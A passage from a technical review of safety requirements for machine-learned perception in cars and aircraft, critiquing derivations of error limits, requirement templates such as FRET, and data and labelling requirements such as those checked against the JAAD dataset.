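- It misses a pedestrian in at most 1 of 5 frames.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.

The 50 metres is meant to be the distance the car needs to stop comfortably. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car on a damp road loses about 20 km/h per second, so a car at 60 km/h stops in three seconds. They put the stopping distance at around 50 metres, but the car averages half its initial 16.7 metres per second while braking, so it travels only 8.3 × 3 = 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds if it didn't slow down, so they may have left out the factor of one half.

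At 60 km/h, the other 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds, or 45 camera frames, to recognise the pedestrian before it has to brake. But this assumes the car slows by 20 km/h per second, more than half the acceleration of gravity, which few passengers would find comfortable. With gentler braking of 3 m/s², the car needs 46 metres to stop and has only about 0.2 seconds left for recognition. The assumed braking rate therefore determines whether 50 metres is ample or barely enough.

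The limit allows 1 miss in 5 frames because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The second reason suggests that the limit applies to every run of five frames. But a tester could read it as an average of 20%, which would allow nine misses in 45 frames. If all nine came in a row, the car would travel 5 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

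The two readings also require very different detectors. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 20% of the time would miss at least twice in 26% of five-frame runs. Reducing that to 1% of runs would require a miss rate of about 3%.

The 50 cm limit is based on a judgement that it leaves a sufficient safety margin. Pai (2025) comments in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the crossing study gives reasons for its metrics and values but explains only to a limited extent how they follow from safety objectives. That seems fair, although the published reasons do let readers find the problem with the 50 metres.

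Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on a public set of driving videos and tested it. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false alarm rates, was 29% for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These figures don't show whether the detector met the limit of 1 in 5, because that limit applies to sequences of frames, and the researchers had no access to a system that could test sequences. Most pedestrians in the videos were also much closer than 50 metres. If the planned camera has a 60-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall at that distance would be about 38 pixels tall, smaller than anyone in these results.

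### Three stop sign requirements and one score

For the stop sign detector, Paterson and colleagues begin with how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing by the number of signs it meets in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Together with the factors described earlier, such as frame rate and braking, this leads them to three component requirements, though they don't publish numbers for the steps:

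- The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The chance that it reports a sign where none exists is below 1% per frame.
- It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Suppose the acceptable chance of missing a sign is 1%. A detector could find 95 signs out of 100 in every frame and never find the other five, perhaps because they are faded. It would meet the 95% requirement, but the car would miss 5% of signs. The requirement would be safer if it applied to each approach to a sign rather than to all frames together.

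The 1% limit on false signs also looks stricter than it is. At 30 frames a second, it permits a false sign about every 3 seconds. If the planner acted only on signs reported in three consecutive frames, and false reports were independent from frame to frame, there would be about one false stop in nine hours. But a red advertising board may look like a stop sign in frame after frame, and then the three-frame rule doesn't help.

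*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the new standard for cars to the same example but words this requirement differently. It says the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. Read literally, this allows false signs in up to 99% of frames. Presumably it was meant to require either that the detector be right in at least 99% of frames or that it not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, and a supplier would need to know which.

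Both versions then replace the three requirements with a single model requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Paterson and colleagues choose this score because it combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes. However, a detector can reach it and still fail all three component requirements.

In an invented test, 1,000 frames each contain one stop sign and another 1,000 contain none. In order of confidence, the detector's first 470 reports are correct, the next 50 are false reports of signs, each in a different frame without one, and the last 470 are correct. The detector misses the other 60 signs. For signs at 80 metres, its boxes are one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall.

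| Requirement | Limit | This detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | At least 0.90 | About 0.91 |
| Signs found | At least 95% of frames | 94% |
| False signs | Below 1% of empty frames | 5% |
| Position error | At most 1.2 m | About 5 m at a distance of 80 m |

Raising the confidence threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold high enough to bring false signs below 1% would also discard the last 470 correct reports, leaving a recall of 47%.

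The position error assumes that software estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, using the camera from the earlier stop sign calculation, where a sign at 80 metres is about 16 pixels wide. One extra pixel makes the sign seem to be at 75 metres. The overlap with the correct box is still 0.88, well above the usual threshold of 0.5 for counting a detection as correct. A map or a second sensor could supply a better distance, but part of the position requirement would then apply to that source.

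Paterson and colleagues know that the 0.90 needs justification. They propose to calculate distances from video images and show that a box overlap that violates the model requirement also violates the 1.2 metre limit. This would show that a detector within the 1.2 metre limit meets the model requirement, but a safety argument needs to show the converse, that a detector that meets the model requirement stays within the limit.

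Their later steps partly make up for this. When they choose between trained models, they compare misses and false detections separately, and they rerun their checks on the final hardware to see whether the three component requirements still hold. It would be simpler to keep all three as model requirements, at the threshold the car will use, and to use mean average precision only to compare candidate models.

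### Keeping a car in its lane

The lane study by Shahbeigi and colleagues works through the numbers in the most detail. In its example, a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A model finds the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

| Level | Published limit | Basis |
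|---|---|---|
| Car | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ departures from the safe area per hour | Overall safety target |
| Perception | Position error above 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | Lane, car and road geometry; data on component failures |
| Perception | At most 0.94 seconds of guessing from earlier frames | The tracker's need for new detections |
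| Model, errors per frame | Below 0.027 | A formula for errors that persist |
| Model, accuracy | At least 0.889 | The formula, other safeguards and test results |
| Model, recall and precision | Above 0.910 and 0.995 | Combinations of error types |
| Model, position | Mean squared error below "0.66 m" | The 0.66 m position limit |

The perception system gets almost half of the car's risk budget. The 0.94 seconds corresponds to 94 frames, so the camera takes 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

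To get from the budget to an error limit per frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues require the chance of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If frames failed independently, with probability *p* each, the chance that all 143 failed would be *p*¹⁴³, and *p* could be as high as 0.86. This limit is absurdly loose, since a detector that was wrong in 86% of frames would pass. The error comes from assuming independence, when whatever hides a lane marking in one frame will usually still hide it a hundredth of a second later.

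Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise this, so they use a growth factor of 1.05 to make errors more likely as a failure continues. They don't print the full formula, but the following one reproduces their result:

p × (1.05p) × (1.05²p) × … × (1.05¹⁴²p) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Its solution is *p* < 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. But the factors cannot all be probabilities, because with *p* at 0.027 they exceed 1 after about 75 frames, and the last one is more than 27. The table gives the limit under other assumptions.

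| Assumption | Highest error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent frames | 0.86 |
| Growth factor 1.04 | 0.053 |
| Growth factor 1.05, as in the study | 0.027 |
| Growth factor 1.06 | 0.014 |
| Growth factor 1.05, with no factor allowed above 1 | 0.24 |
| Growth factor 1.05, with a budget 1,000 times larger | 0.028 |

The limit therefore depends far more on the growth factor than on the risk budget. Changing the factor by 0.01 roughly doubles or halves the limit, while multiplying the budget by 1,000 hardly affects it. The study gives no measurement to support its factor of 1.05. A team could estimate the factor from test drives by counting how often a failure that has lasted 10 or 20 frames continues into the next frame.

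The formula also applies an hourly budget to a single stretch of 143 frames, although an hour contains about 2,500 such stretches. Correcting this would lower the limit only from 0.027 to about 0.026, because the limit changes very little with the budget. In a more realistic model of persistent errors, the same mistake could affect the limit much more.

The final accuracy requirement is 0.889, which allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times the 0.027. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the calculated limit against safeguards elsewhere in the car and offline validation results. This may be reasonable, and 0.111 is within the limit of 0.24 that results from keeping the probabilities at or below 1. But they don't state how much each safeguard contributes, so nobody can recalculate the 0.889 if a safeguard changes.

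The recall and precision limits have a similar problem. Shahbeigi and colleagues combine the 0.027 limit on errors with a limit of 0.798 on frames in which the model reports no marking, whether or not one is there. The 0.798 comes from assuming that 94 frames fail independently, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the growth factor used for the 0.027 limit, the second limit would be about 0.08.

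Even if one accepts both limits, they don't lead to the published figures, because they would allow a recall as low as 0.88 and a precision as low as 0.87. The derivation must use another constraint, perhaps a decision on how to split the permitted errors between missed and false markings. Allowing misses in 2% of frames and false markings in 0.1% would give almost exactly 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision.

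The recall and precision limits also do not guarantee the error rate of 0.027 from which they were derived. On a well-marked highway, nearly every frame contains a marking, so a recall of 0.910 allows misses in about 9% of frames, more than three times that rate.

The last requirement has a problem with units. Mean squared error is in square metres, so a limit of 0.66 means a typical error of √0.66, or about 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres the car can tolerate. The matching limit would be 0.66², or about 0.44 square metres. Even that would limit only the average. A model that was exact in 90% of frames and wrong by 2 metres in the other 10% would meet it, with a mean squared error of 0.40. If the bad frames came in a row, the model could steer the car out of its lane.

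Shahbeigi and colleagues leave their full derivations to later work and cover performance in only one partial domain, in sunshine. They also accept that no probability can cover systematic failures, where a particular input makes the model fail every time. Developers have to remove these failures, and if they find a reproducible one during validation, they have to go through the safety process again. This rule is sensible and arguably protects better than the 0.889 figure.

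### The steps in general

Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, works through an aviation example whose steps are easier to follow. A system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect no-entry signs and warn the pilots before they enter a restricted area. The pilots are expected to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure.

1. **Start with the acceptable rate of the harmful event.** For a minor failure it is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
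2. **Divide it among the parts.** An analysis of how the parts can fail gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
3. **Convert it to a single encounter.** An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴.
4. **Work out how many chances the model gets.** The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and detection starts at 85 metres. The pilot's 3-second reaction takes up 46 metres and braking takes up 20. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for 12 frames.
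5. **Choose how to combine the frames.** The system confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least 6 of the 12.
6. **Solve for the error rate per frame.** If frames are independent, a miss rate of 0.124 just meets the budget. Pai chooses 0.1 for a margin.
7. **Work out how much test data is needed.** Pai's formula gives at least 26,393 independent images.

The calculation is correct. At a miss rate of 0.1, the chance of at least 7 misses in 12 independent frames is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The stopping distance is also correct, unlike the one for the pedestrian crossing.

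The result still depends on choices made in the analysis. An earlier study of the same system, which Pai corrects, allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and confirmed a sign after 5 detections. Pai also leaves out false alarms for now and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Errors that come together

The weakest point of this derivation, too, is the assumption that errors in different frames are independent. Twelve frames taken within 1.2 seconds show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses a dirty sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

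Suppose the model misses one sign in 1,000 in every frame where that sign appears, and misses each of the others independently in 9.9% of frames. Its overall miss rate is just under 0.1, so it meets the per-frame requirement. But the system misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the rate allowed.

Pai acknowledges that the frames are not independent but defends assuming that they are. He uses the assumption only to set the requirements, and the team must then test the component on realistic sequences. The requirements include both the miss rate per frame and the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, so a component that misses whole signs too often would fail the test of that limit.

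This defence works if somebody runs that test. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, a team needs about 15,000 approaches to signs without a miss. A model supplier is more likely to measure the miss rate on single images, which is much cheaper. The 26,393 test images would also need to come from thousands of different approaches, because 12 frames of one approach are far from being 12 independent samples.

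When a team divides a budget among parts that must all work, it adds up their failure probabilities. The chance that at least one of them fails can't be more than this sum, even if their failures are correlated. Correlation is a problem when the team multiplies probabilities, as when a system relies on several frames or on a backup sensor. Two sensors that each miss 1 object in 1,000 would both miss only 1 in a million if their errors were independent, but they could both miss 1 in 1,000 if the same fog blinded them.

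A team can deal with this by setting a limit on consecutive misses, counting results by sign or pedestrian instead of by frame, or measuring how long failures last. Counting by sign is probably the easiest, since developers can often use the images they already have if they know which images show the same sign.

### Averages in place of limits

The lane model's mean squared error can hide a few dangerous results, just as the stop sign detector's average score over all weather conditions can.

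*Perception contracts* are a stricter alternative. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a contract as a rule that gives the set of outputs the perception component may produce for each true state of the car. If the car is 30 cm left of the lane's centre, for example, the contract might allow any estimate between 10 and 50 cm to the left. The set has to include everything the real component produces in a stated part of the environment, and the car has to stay safe whichever of these outputs it receives. Engineers can then prove that the car won't leave its lane without assuming anything about whether errors are independent.

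The proof applies only while the contract holds, so it no longer covers the car if the model misses a marking completely and its estimate falls outside the set. The team still has to estimate how often this happens, and probably how long it lasts. But the contract separates the errors the car can tolerate from those it can't, which a mean squared error doesn't do.

### Writing the limit down

Some of these problems come from wording. For example, it is unclear whether "1 in 5 frames" applies to every run of five. Requirement templates are meant to prevent such problems by giving the writer a fixed set of fields to fill in.

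The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) is a common template for ordinary systems, in which a requirement has the form of a condition and a response. In the example from Shahbeigi and colleagues, the detector must send lane positions to the tracker whenever markings are visible. This requirement is clear, but it includes no allowed error rate, so one missed frame in a million would violate it.

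*Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes a NASA tool that translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic, a mathematical language for stating what must be true at which times. FRET also explains each requirement's exact meaning in words and diagrams and lets engineers simulate it, so they can check whether they wrote what they meant.

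The original FRET could not express probabilities, which requirements for learned components often need. *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analyses 770 requirements from missions and industrial projects that use AI, along with others from research papers and a NASA project. It reports that most of the requirements collected used probabilities. One example is that a robot must identify rocks with 80% accuracy.

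NASA's researchers have since added a field for this. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes the extended language and its automatic translation into a probabilistic logic. In an example from Mavridou and colleagues, an aircraft "shall with probability < 0.001 eventually satisfy" a condition such as turning too far.

Shahbeigi and colleagues extend the original FRET template differently, by adding fields for machine learning. The middle column below shows the requirement for finding stop signs rewritten with these fields and invented values.

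| Field | Possible entry | What the entry settles |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Daylight, no more than light rain | Where the limit applies |
| Condition | A stop sign on the car's path is within 80 m | Which frames count |
| Metric | Share of frames in which the detector finds the sign | What to measure |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | At least 95% | What counts as good enough |
| Input number | All frames of one approach | Whether the detector may miss some signs completely |
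| Probability of failure | At most 1 approach in 1,000 | How many bad approaches are acceptable |
| Confidence | 95% | How sure the tests must make the team |

The "input number" field is especially useful here because a team that fills it in has to decide whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all frames together. Applying it to each sign rules out the detector that never finds five out of every 100 signs. The meaning of the confidence field is less settled, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave it to later work.

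Filling in a template doesn't ensure that the numbers in it are right. All of the lane study's limits would fit into these fields, including the mean squared error with the wrong unit. A tool that checked units could catch that error, but it couldn't determine whether 1.05 is a good growth factor.

Templates also don't record why a team chose a number. FRET lets engineers arrange requirements as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, notes that this arrangement is only for organisation and creates no logical link between them. Shahbeigi and colleagues do better with a traceability table that points from each requirement to the paragraph that justifies it, although that paragraph gives no calculation for the 0.889.

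Engineers have to use judgement to decide how much margin to leave and how far to trust a safeguard, because no formula determines either. A useful record for the 0.889 figure would list the calculated limit of 0.027, each safeguard the team relied on, how many errors it expected that safeguard to catch, and who agreed to the figure. If a later version of the car lost one of the safeguards, engineers could then calculate a new limit instead of keeping 0.889.

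## Specifying by example: concepts, data and labels

A limit on missed pedestrians is hard to apply until people agree on what counts as a pedestrian. Nearly everyone would include a woman walking over a crossing but might disagree about a man in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window. Similarly, doctors can list the warning signs of a "suspicious lesion" and point to examples, but still disagree about a particular scan. Neither term has a complete definition, which is largely why developers train models on examples.

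Developers can supplement the examples by writing down some properties of a correct answer, using human eyesight as a reference, or forbidding combinations of outputs that make no sense. All of these methods leave gaps in the definition that the data and their labels have to fill.

### Properties of a correct answer

A partial specification is a set of properties that correct behaviour must have, without a full definition of that behaviour. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, who wrote *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, want developers to write the strongest one they can. Their examples for pedestrians include these:

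- An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing, is a pedestrian.
- A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.
- If a detector finds a pedestrian in an image, it still finds one after the contents of the image move one pixel to the right.

Each property covers an unlimited number of images, unlike a finite training set. Developers can use the properties to find bad labels, generate test images or catch impossible outputs while the car is driving. They could also hand-write a fallback rule that treats every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian when the detector has low confidence. The rule would mistake litter bins for pedestrians, but it would miss few people.

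Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a specification matters under ISO 26262. Without one, only about half of the standard's testing methods apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. With one, 97% apply, even to a neural network that nobody can interpret. For verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs, the figure for such a network is only 26%. A partial specification presumably helps less than a complete one.

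The sample properties also have exceptions, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the first two are very likely to hold. A mannequin in a shop window has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. A person on a horse can be taller than 8 feet, and the UK has special crossings for horse riders. The rule about moving the image fails if a tester applies it repeatedly, because the pedestrian eventually leaves the picture.

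A deeper difficulty is that "leg" and "torso" have no complete definition either, so the first property explains one undefined term with several others. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. One remedy is to describe the body as a wire frame that software can fit to an image, but the software they mention also learns partly from examples.

### Human eyesight as a reference

A requirement that a model tolerate some change to an image needs a limit on the size of the change. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposes basing the limit on human perception, so that a model should tolerate any change that would not alter what a person perceives. A robustness requirement then specifies a precisely defined change, a range of strengths for it, and what should happen to each output. For example,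 if a pedestrian moves to the left in the image, the detector's box should move left by the same distance and keep its size and label.

They tried this on one street scene with YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. They added random noise that, according to a formula for visibility, people can't see. The detector then mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed before. Both changes broke the requirement, even though finding the car was an improvement.

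The formula seems doubtful because it classified noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible in this image. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, noise at that limit typically changes a pixel by about a quarter of the range, which people would surely notice. The test used a variance of only 0.001, so its result is probably still valid.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, went on to test people. They first needed a common scale, because the same setting can have opposite effects on two images. Brightening a dark photograph may make a car easier to see, and brightening a pale one may hide it. Their scale runs from 0 to 1:

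- The visual change is 0 if people can't see the change, or if it improves the image.
- Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the changed image is as good as the original.

Both cases still rely on formulas. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers chose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, from a checklist of hazards for computer vision. For each kind they made 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs.
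2. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether they showed a car. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.
3. The researchers sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

For frost this point was 0.84, so a model's accuracy on frosted images must be no lower than on the originals up to that amount of visual change. A second requirement covers consistency, which is how often the model keeps its answer after the change. Checking it doesn't require correct labels, and its limit for frost is 0.91. The accuracy limits for other changes ranged from 0.48 for colour shifts to 0.98 for blur. The paper gives both 0.8 and 0.87 for brightness, so a team that wanted to use that limit would have to ask which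 is right.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some fell much further short than others. The six trained on ordinary photographs lost between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the seven trained on very small, blurry images lost between 0.8 and 8 points.

The statistical test also made passing very hard. ResNet50, one of the six, was right on 99.5% of the originals and 99.1% of the noisy versions. Given the published scatter between samples, it would have had to score about 1 percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones to pass, which would put it above 100%. The losses are therefore more informative than the fact that no model passed. The consistency requirement was useful because it covered a weakness not visible in the accuracy scores. One model ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images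 but last for keeping its answers.

These requirements limit only how much the change harms the model's performance, so a model that was poor to begin with can still meet them. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a model passes although it is right on only one third of the originals and one third of the brightened versions. A team therefore still needs to set a minimum recall. The method also relies on the labels of an existing dataset to define what counts as a car, and it does not cover changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as different clothes on a pedestrian.

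A requirement based on the human limits may be too lenient for driving, because a driver watches the road for much longer than 200 milliseconds and could probably recognise a car through heavier frost. The limits also apply only to one task and one kind of image. On the small, blurry images, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Finally, the limits depend on the number of participants, because a real drop in accuracy is harder to detect with fewer answers, which makes the tolerated range look wider.

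### Rules about the outputs

Some errors can be detected from a model's output alone, such as a traffic light labelled both red and green. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues argue in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that developers should write rules against such outputs in formal logic before they collect any data.

ROAD-R is a set of 22 driving videos with 243 rules about which of 41 labels can go together. Researchers trained six models on the videos in the usual way. At least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence threshold the researchers chose. One model labelled a traffic light red, then labelled it both red and green in the next frame. The 89% includes both trivial and dangerous violations, so it doesn't measure how often a car would have been misled.

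The other example is a person's risk of developing diabetes, which can't be lower within ten years than within five. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained four kinds of model on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the risk within one year, two years and so on up to ten. For two kinds of model, about 20% of patients received predictions that fell at some point as the period got longer. For the other two, one of them a neural network, more than 99% did. The kind with the fewest of these errors was the least accurate at five years, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have exposed the problem.

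Developers can penalise violations during training, which makes them rarer, or design the model so that it can't produce them. For diabetes, a model could predict an additional risk of zero or more for each year and add these up, so that the total can't fall from one year to the next.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that calls a red light green satisfies the rule about colours. A model that gives everybody a diabetes risk of 1% after one year, 2% after two and so on satisfies the rule about time, but would be useless to a doctor. The rules are also useful for checking labels. In ROAD-R's training data, for example, some labels describe a vehicle as both approaching and moving away.

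### What the data have to contain

None of these methods specifies that a person on crutches under an umbrella is a pedestrian. A detector has to learn that from pictures, so someone has to make sure the training set includes them. Salay and Czarnecki don't accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because it is always incomplete and may not be representative. They therefore want software safety requirements to include both a partial specification and requirements for the data.

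A common scheme, which AMLAS also uses, groups data requirements under four properties. Relevant data belong to the intended task and setting. Complete data cover the range of conditions. Accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data don't neglect any important class or feature. In their pedestrian-crossing study, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 requirements of these kinds (RQ4 to RQ17) for a car meant to drive on UK roads in daylight. They then checked whether JAAD, the public set of driving videos on which they had trained their detector, met them.

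| Property | Requirement | Did JAAD meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Roads seen from a vehicle, with crossings of UK types (RQ4, RQ5) | No: filmed in North America and Eastern Europe, with no pelican crossings (a UK type with push-button signals) |
| Relevance | Types of pedestrian who use UK crossings (RQ6) | No: children and a man with a buggy, but nobody with a disability, no variety of skin colour or ethnicity, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
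| Relevance | Image format and camera position like the car's (RQ7, RQ8) | Yes |
| Completeness | A sufficient range of environments and pedestrians (RQ9, RQ10) | In part: snow and rain but no fog or sunset; various ages and heights but nobody running |
| Completeness | A sufficient range of distances (RQ11) | No: most pedestrians are very close |
| Completeness | A sufficient range of partly hidden pedestrians (RQ12) | Some examples, perhaps too few |
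| Completeness | A sufficient range of effects of system faults, such as a scratched lens (RQ13) | No examples |
| Accuracy | Boxes that hold the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large; every pedestrian labelled (RQ14 to RQ16) | Unknown: little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Balance | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature (RQ17) | Not shown: users of a public dataset don't control the numbers |

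At most, JAAD clearly met the two requirements about the camera, and one of these is open to doubt. Gauerhof and colleagues explain that lenses differ in how they distort an image and darken its edges, but they accepted JAAD's consumer video cameras because the resolution was compatible. On most other points, they suggest collecting more data or altering existing images, for example by adding fog or masking part of a pedestrian. They expected a public dataset to fall short but still consider one useful for exploring a problem and refining the requirements.

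Correctly labelled data can still be irrelevant to a system's intended purpose. Giunchiglia and colleagues recall that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers used a common dataset of children's chest scans as their examples of patients without the disease, so their models learned to tell adults from children. A requirement that all scans come from patients of the intended age would have excluded that dataset.

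The limits on boxes are the most exact of the data requirements, but they may be too loose for their purpose, which is to let testers check a pedestrian's position to within 50 cm. The limits allow a box for someone 1.7 metres tall to be 17 cm too tall. If all of the excess is below the feet, software that uses the camera from the earlier 5-pixel example and estimates distance from the bottom of the box would place a person at about 45 metres when they are 50 metres away. The car in the study has a stereo camera, which can measure distance in another way, but a team with a single camera would need tighter labels.

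### How much is sufficient

All five completeness requirements contain the phrase "sufficient range", and RQ17 contains "comparable". Two engineers could look at the same videos and reasonably disagree about whether the videos comply. Shahbeigi and Hawkins argue more generally that "sufficiency" and "correctness" mean little without something to compare the data with.

A team can compare the model's results across different kinds of example. For crowded crossings, Gauerhof and colleagues suggest adding more examples of groups if the detector does worse on people in groups than on individuals. In their own results, among people 100 to 200 pixels tall, the average miss rate was 8% for those in full view and 26% for those more than three-quarters hidden. More examples of hidden people might narrow this difference, although a person who is mostly hidden will always be harder to find. The comparison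 works only for kinds of example that are in the data. JAAD has no umbrellas, so testing on it can't reveal a weakness with umbrellas.

To find concepts that are missing from a dataset altogether, a team needs a list of concepts that comes from another source. Barzamini and Rahimi proposed a way to build one in 2022, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no other work on this problem. As they describe it, the framework searches for the concepts that matter in a field and their variations, partly by analyzing text automatically, and vets the results. It then identifies which of these concepts the dataset contains and uses the gap to assess the quality of the data.

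For pedestrians, such a list would probably include umbrellas and wheelchairs, and the comparison would show that JAAD lacks them. But a single score might not show which concepts are missing. A dataset could cover 38 of 40 concepts and still lack wheelchairs and small children. Texts may also leave out things that everybody takes for granted. Even when a concept is present, the comparison doesn't show how many examples of it the model needs.

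A team can calculate that number statistically for test data. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people with umbrellas, the team needs to test it on about 300 of them without a miss. These should be 300 different people rather than 300 frames of the same few people. Training data has no equally simple formula, so the team can add examples until the results for that group stop improving, then record the number and the reason in place of the word "sufficient".

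### Labels as requirements

An annotator who draws a box around a man in a wheelchair and labels it "pedestrian" decides a small part of what the system should do. The model learns from that label and testers measure the model against it, so the label works like a requirement, although people usually don't review it as one.

People also change their minds about such decisions. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts' second labels agreed with their first 81.7% of the time, and the change was statistically significant for six of the nine. Kulesza and colleagues call this concept evolution, because a person's idea of the category develops as they see more examples.

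The effect on tests can be large. If the labels in such a task were yes or no and labellers' errors were random, an agreement of 81.7% would mean that about 10% of the labels in each session were wrong. A perfect model would then score only about 90% against those labels, so no model could be expected to meet a 95% requirement. Pedestrians are probably easier to label consistently than web pages, but a team can check by giving its labellers some of the same images again a few weeks later.

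Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that lets people sort doubtful items into named groups and tag them. A labeller who changes their mind about one kind of item can then move the whole group. People who used the tool labelled more consistently.

People also interpret the same instructions differently. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, note that comprehensive guidelines are often impractical to write, even for concepts that seem simple. Screening out careless workers, the usual remedy, doesn't help when the problem lies in the guidelines, because two careful people can read them differently.

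Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, treat the labelling guidelines as requirements from the start. DARS consists of two documents. The first is a "negotiation card", which the people who need the data and those who will label it fill in before labelling begins. It records the system's goals, the conditions the data should represent, legal limits, tools, class definitions, quality checks, and who may change the guidelines. The team then writes the second, a set of requirements in a fixed form. Each requirement states what has to appear for it to apply, in what setting, what the labeller does, and within what limits. It also has a reason, a test, a visual example and a link back to the card, which provides the traceability most labels lack.

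The worked example is an emergency braking system for city streets. Some of its rules settle cases that people might otherwise decide differently:

- A person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and a person on one is a rider.
- A person in a wheelchair is a rider with the extra label "wheelchair", because the car predicts speed from the class and wheelchairs are slower than other vehicles.
- The labeller ignores a reflection in a shop window, since it could cause the car to brake for nothing.
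- For a partly hidden pedestrian, the box covers the estimated full body down to the feet, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the point of contact with the ground.

Salay and Czarnecki count a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, so the same person gets different labels in the two works. Neither label is wrong, because the right one depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A detector trained on one project's labels could therefore give another project's planner the wrong labels.

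Another rule in the example conflicts with the relevance of the data. To protect privacy, all faces must be blurred before the labellers see the images. If the developers also trained the model on the blurred images, it would learn from images of people who look different from those it will encounter on the road.

The quality checks are demanding too. The labels must include more than 99% of road users, and a weekly audit covers 10% of the material, or 100 frames from a batch of 1,000. If those frames showed 300 road users, the auditors could confirm the 99% with 95% confidence only by finding no missing labels. One test that Peng and colleagues suggest for boxes requires an overlap of 0.95 with the "ground truth", which is itself a box that somebody drew. This test is much stricter than the crossing study's 10% rule, which permits boxes with an overlap of about 0.83.

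Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS against 18 types of labelling error known from the car industry and their 44 root causes. By their count, the card addresses 29 of the causes and the individual requirements address 18. Every type of error has at least one cause that DARS addresses. The card's higher count suggests that many errors start with poor agreement between organisations, before any labelling is done.

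This evaluation is a weak test, as Peng and colleagues partly acknowledge. They judged their own method on paper, against a list of errors from earlier work by members of the same group, and no company has yet used DARS in a trial that measured errors. They also accept that DARS can't prevent tired or biased labelling. It seems sensible to adopt the written reasons and the rules for difficult cases now, since they take little effort, but to wait for a trial before relying on DARS to reduce errors.

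### Balanced data or real frequencies

RQ17 calls for comparable numbers of each relevant class and feature, but these are not equally common on real streets. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a dataset that matches the street includes wheelchair users in that proportion, while a balanced one includes far more. Either dataset could be called "representative", the term the EU's AI Act uses for data.

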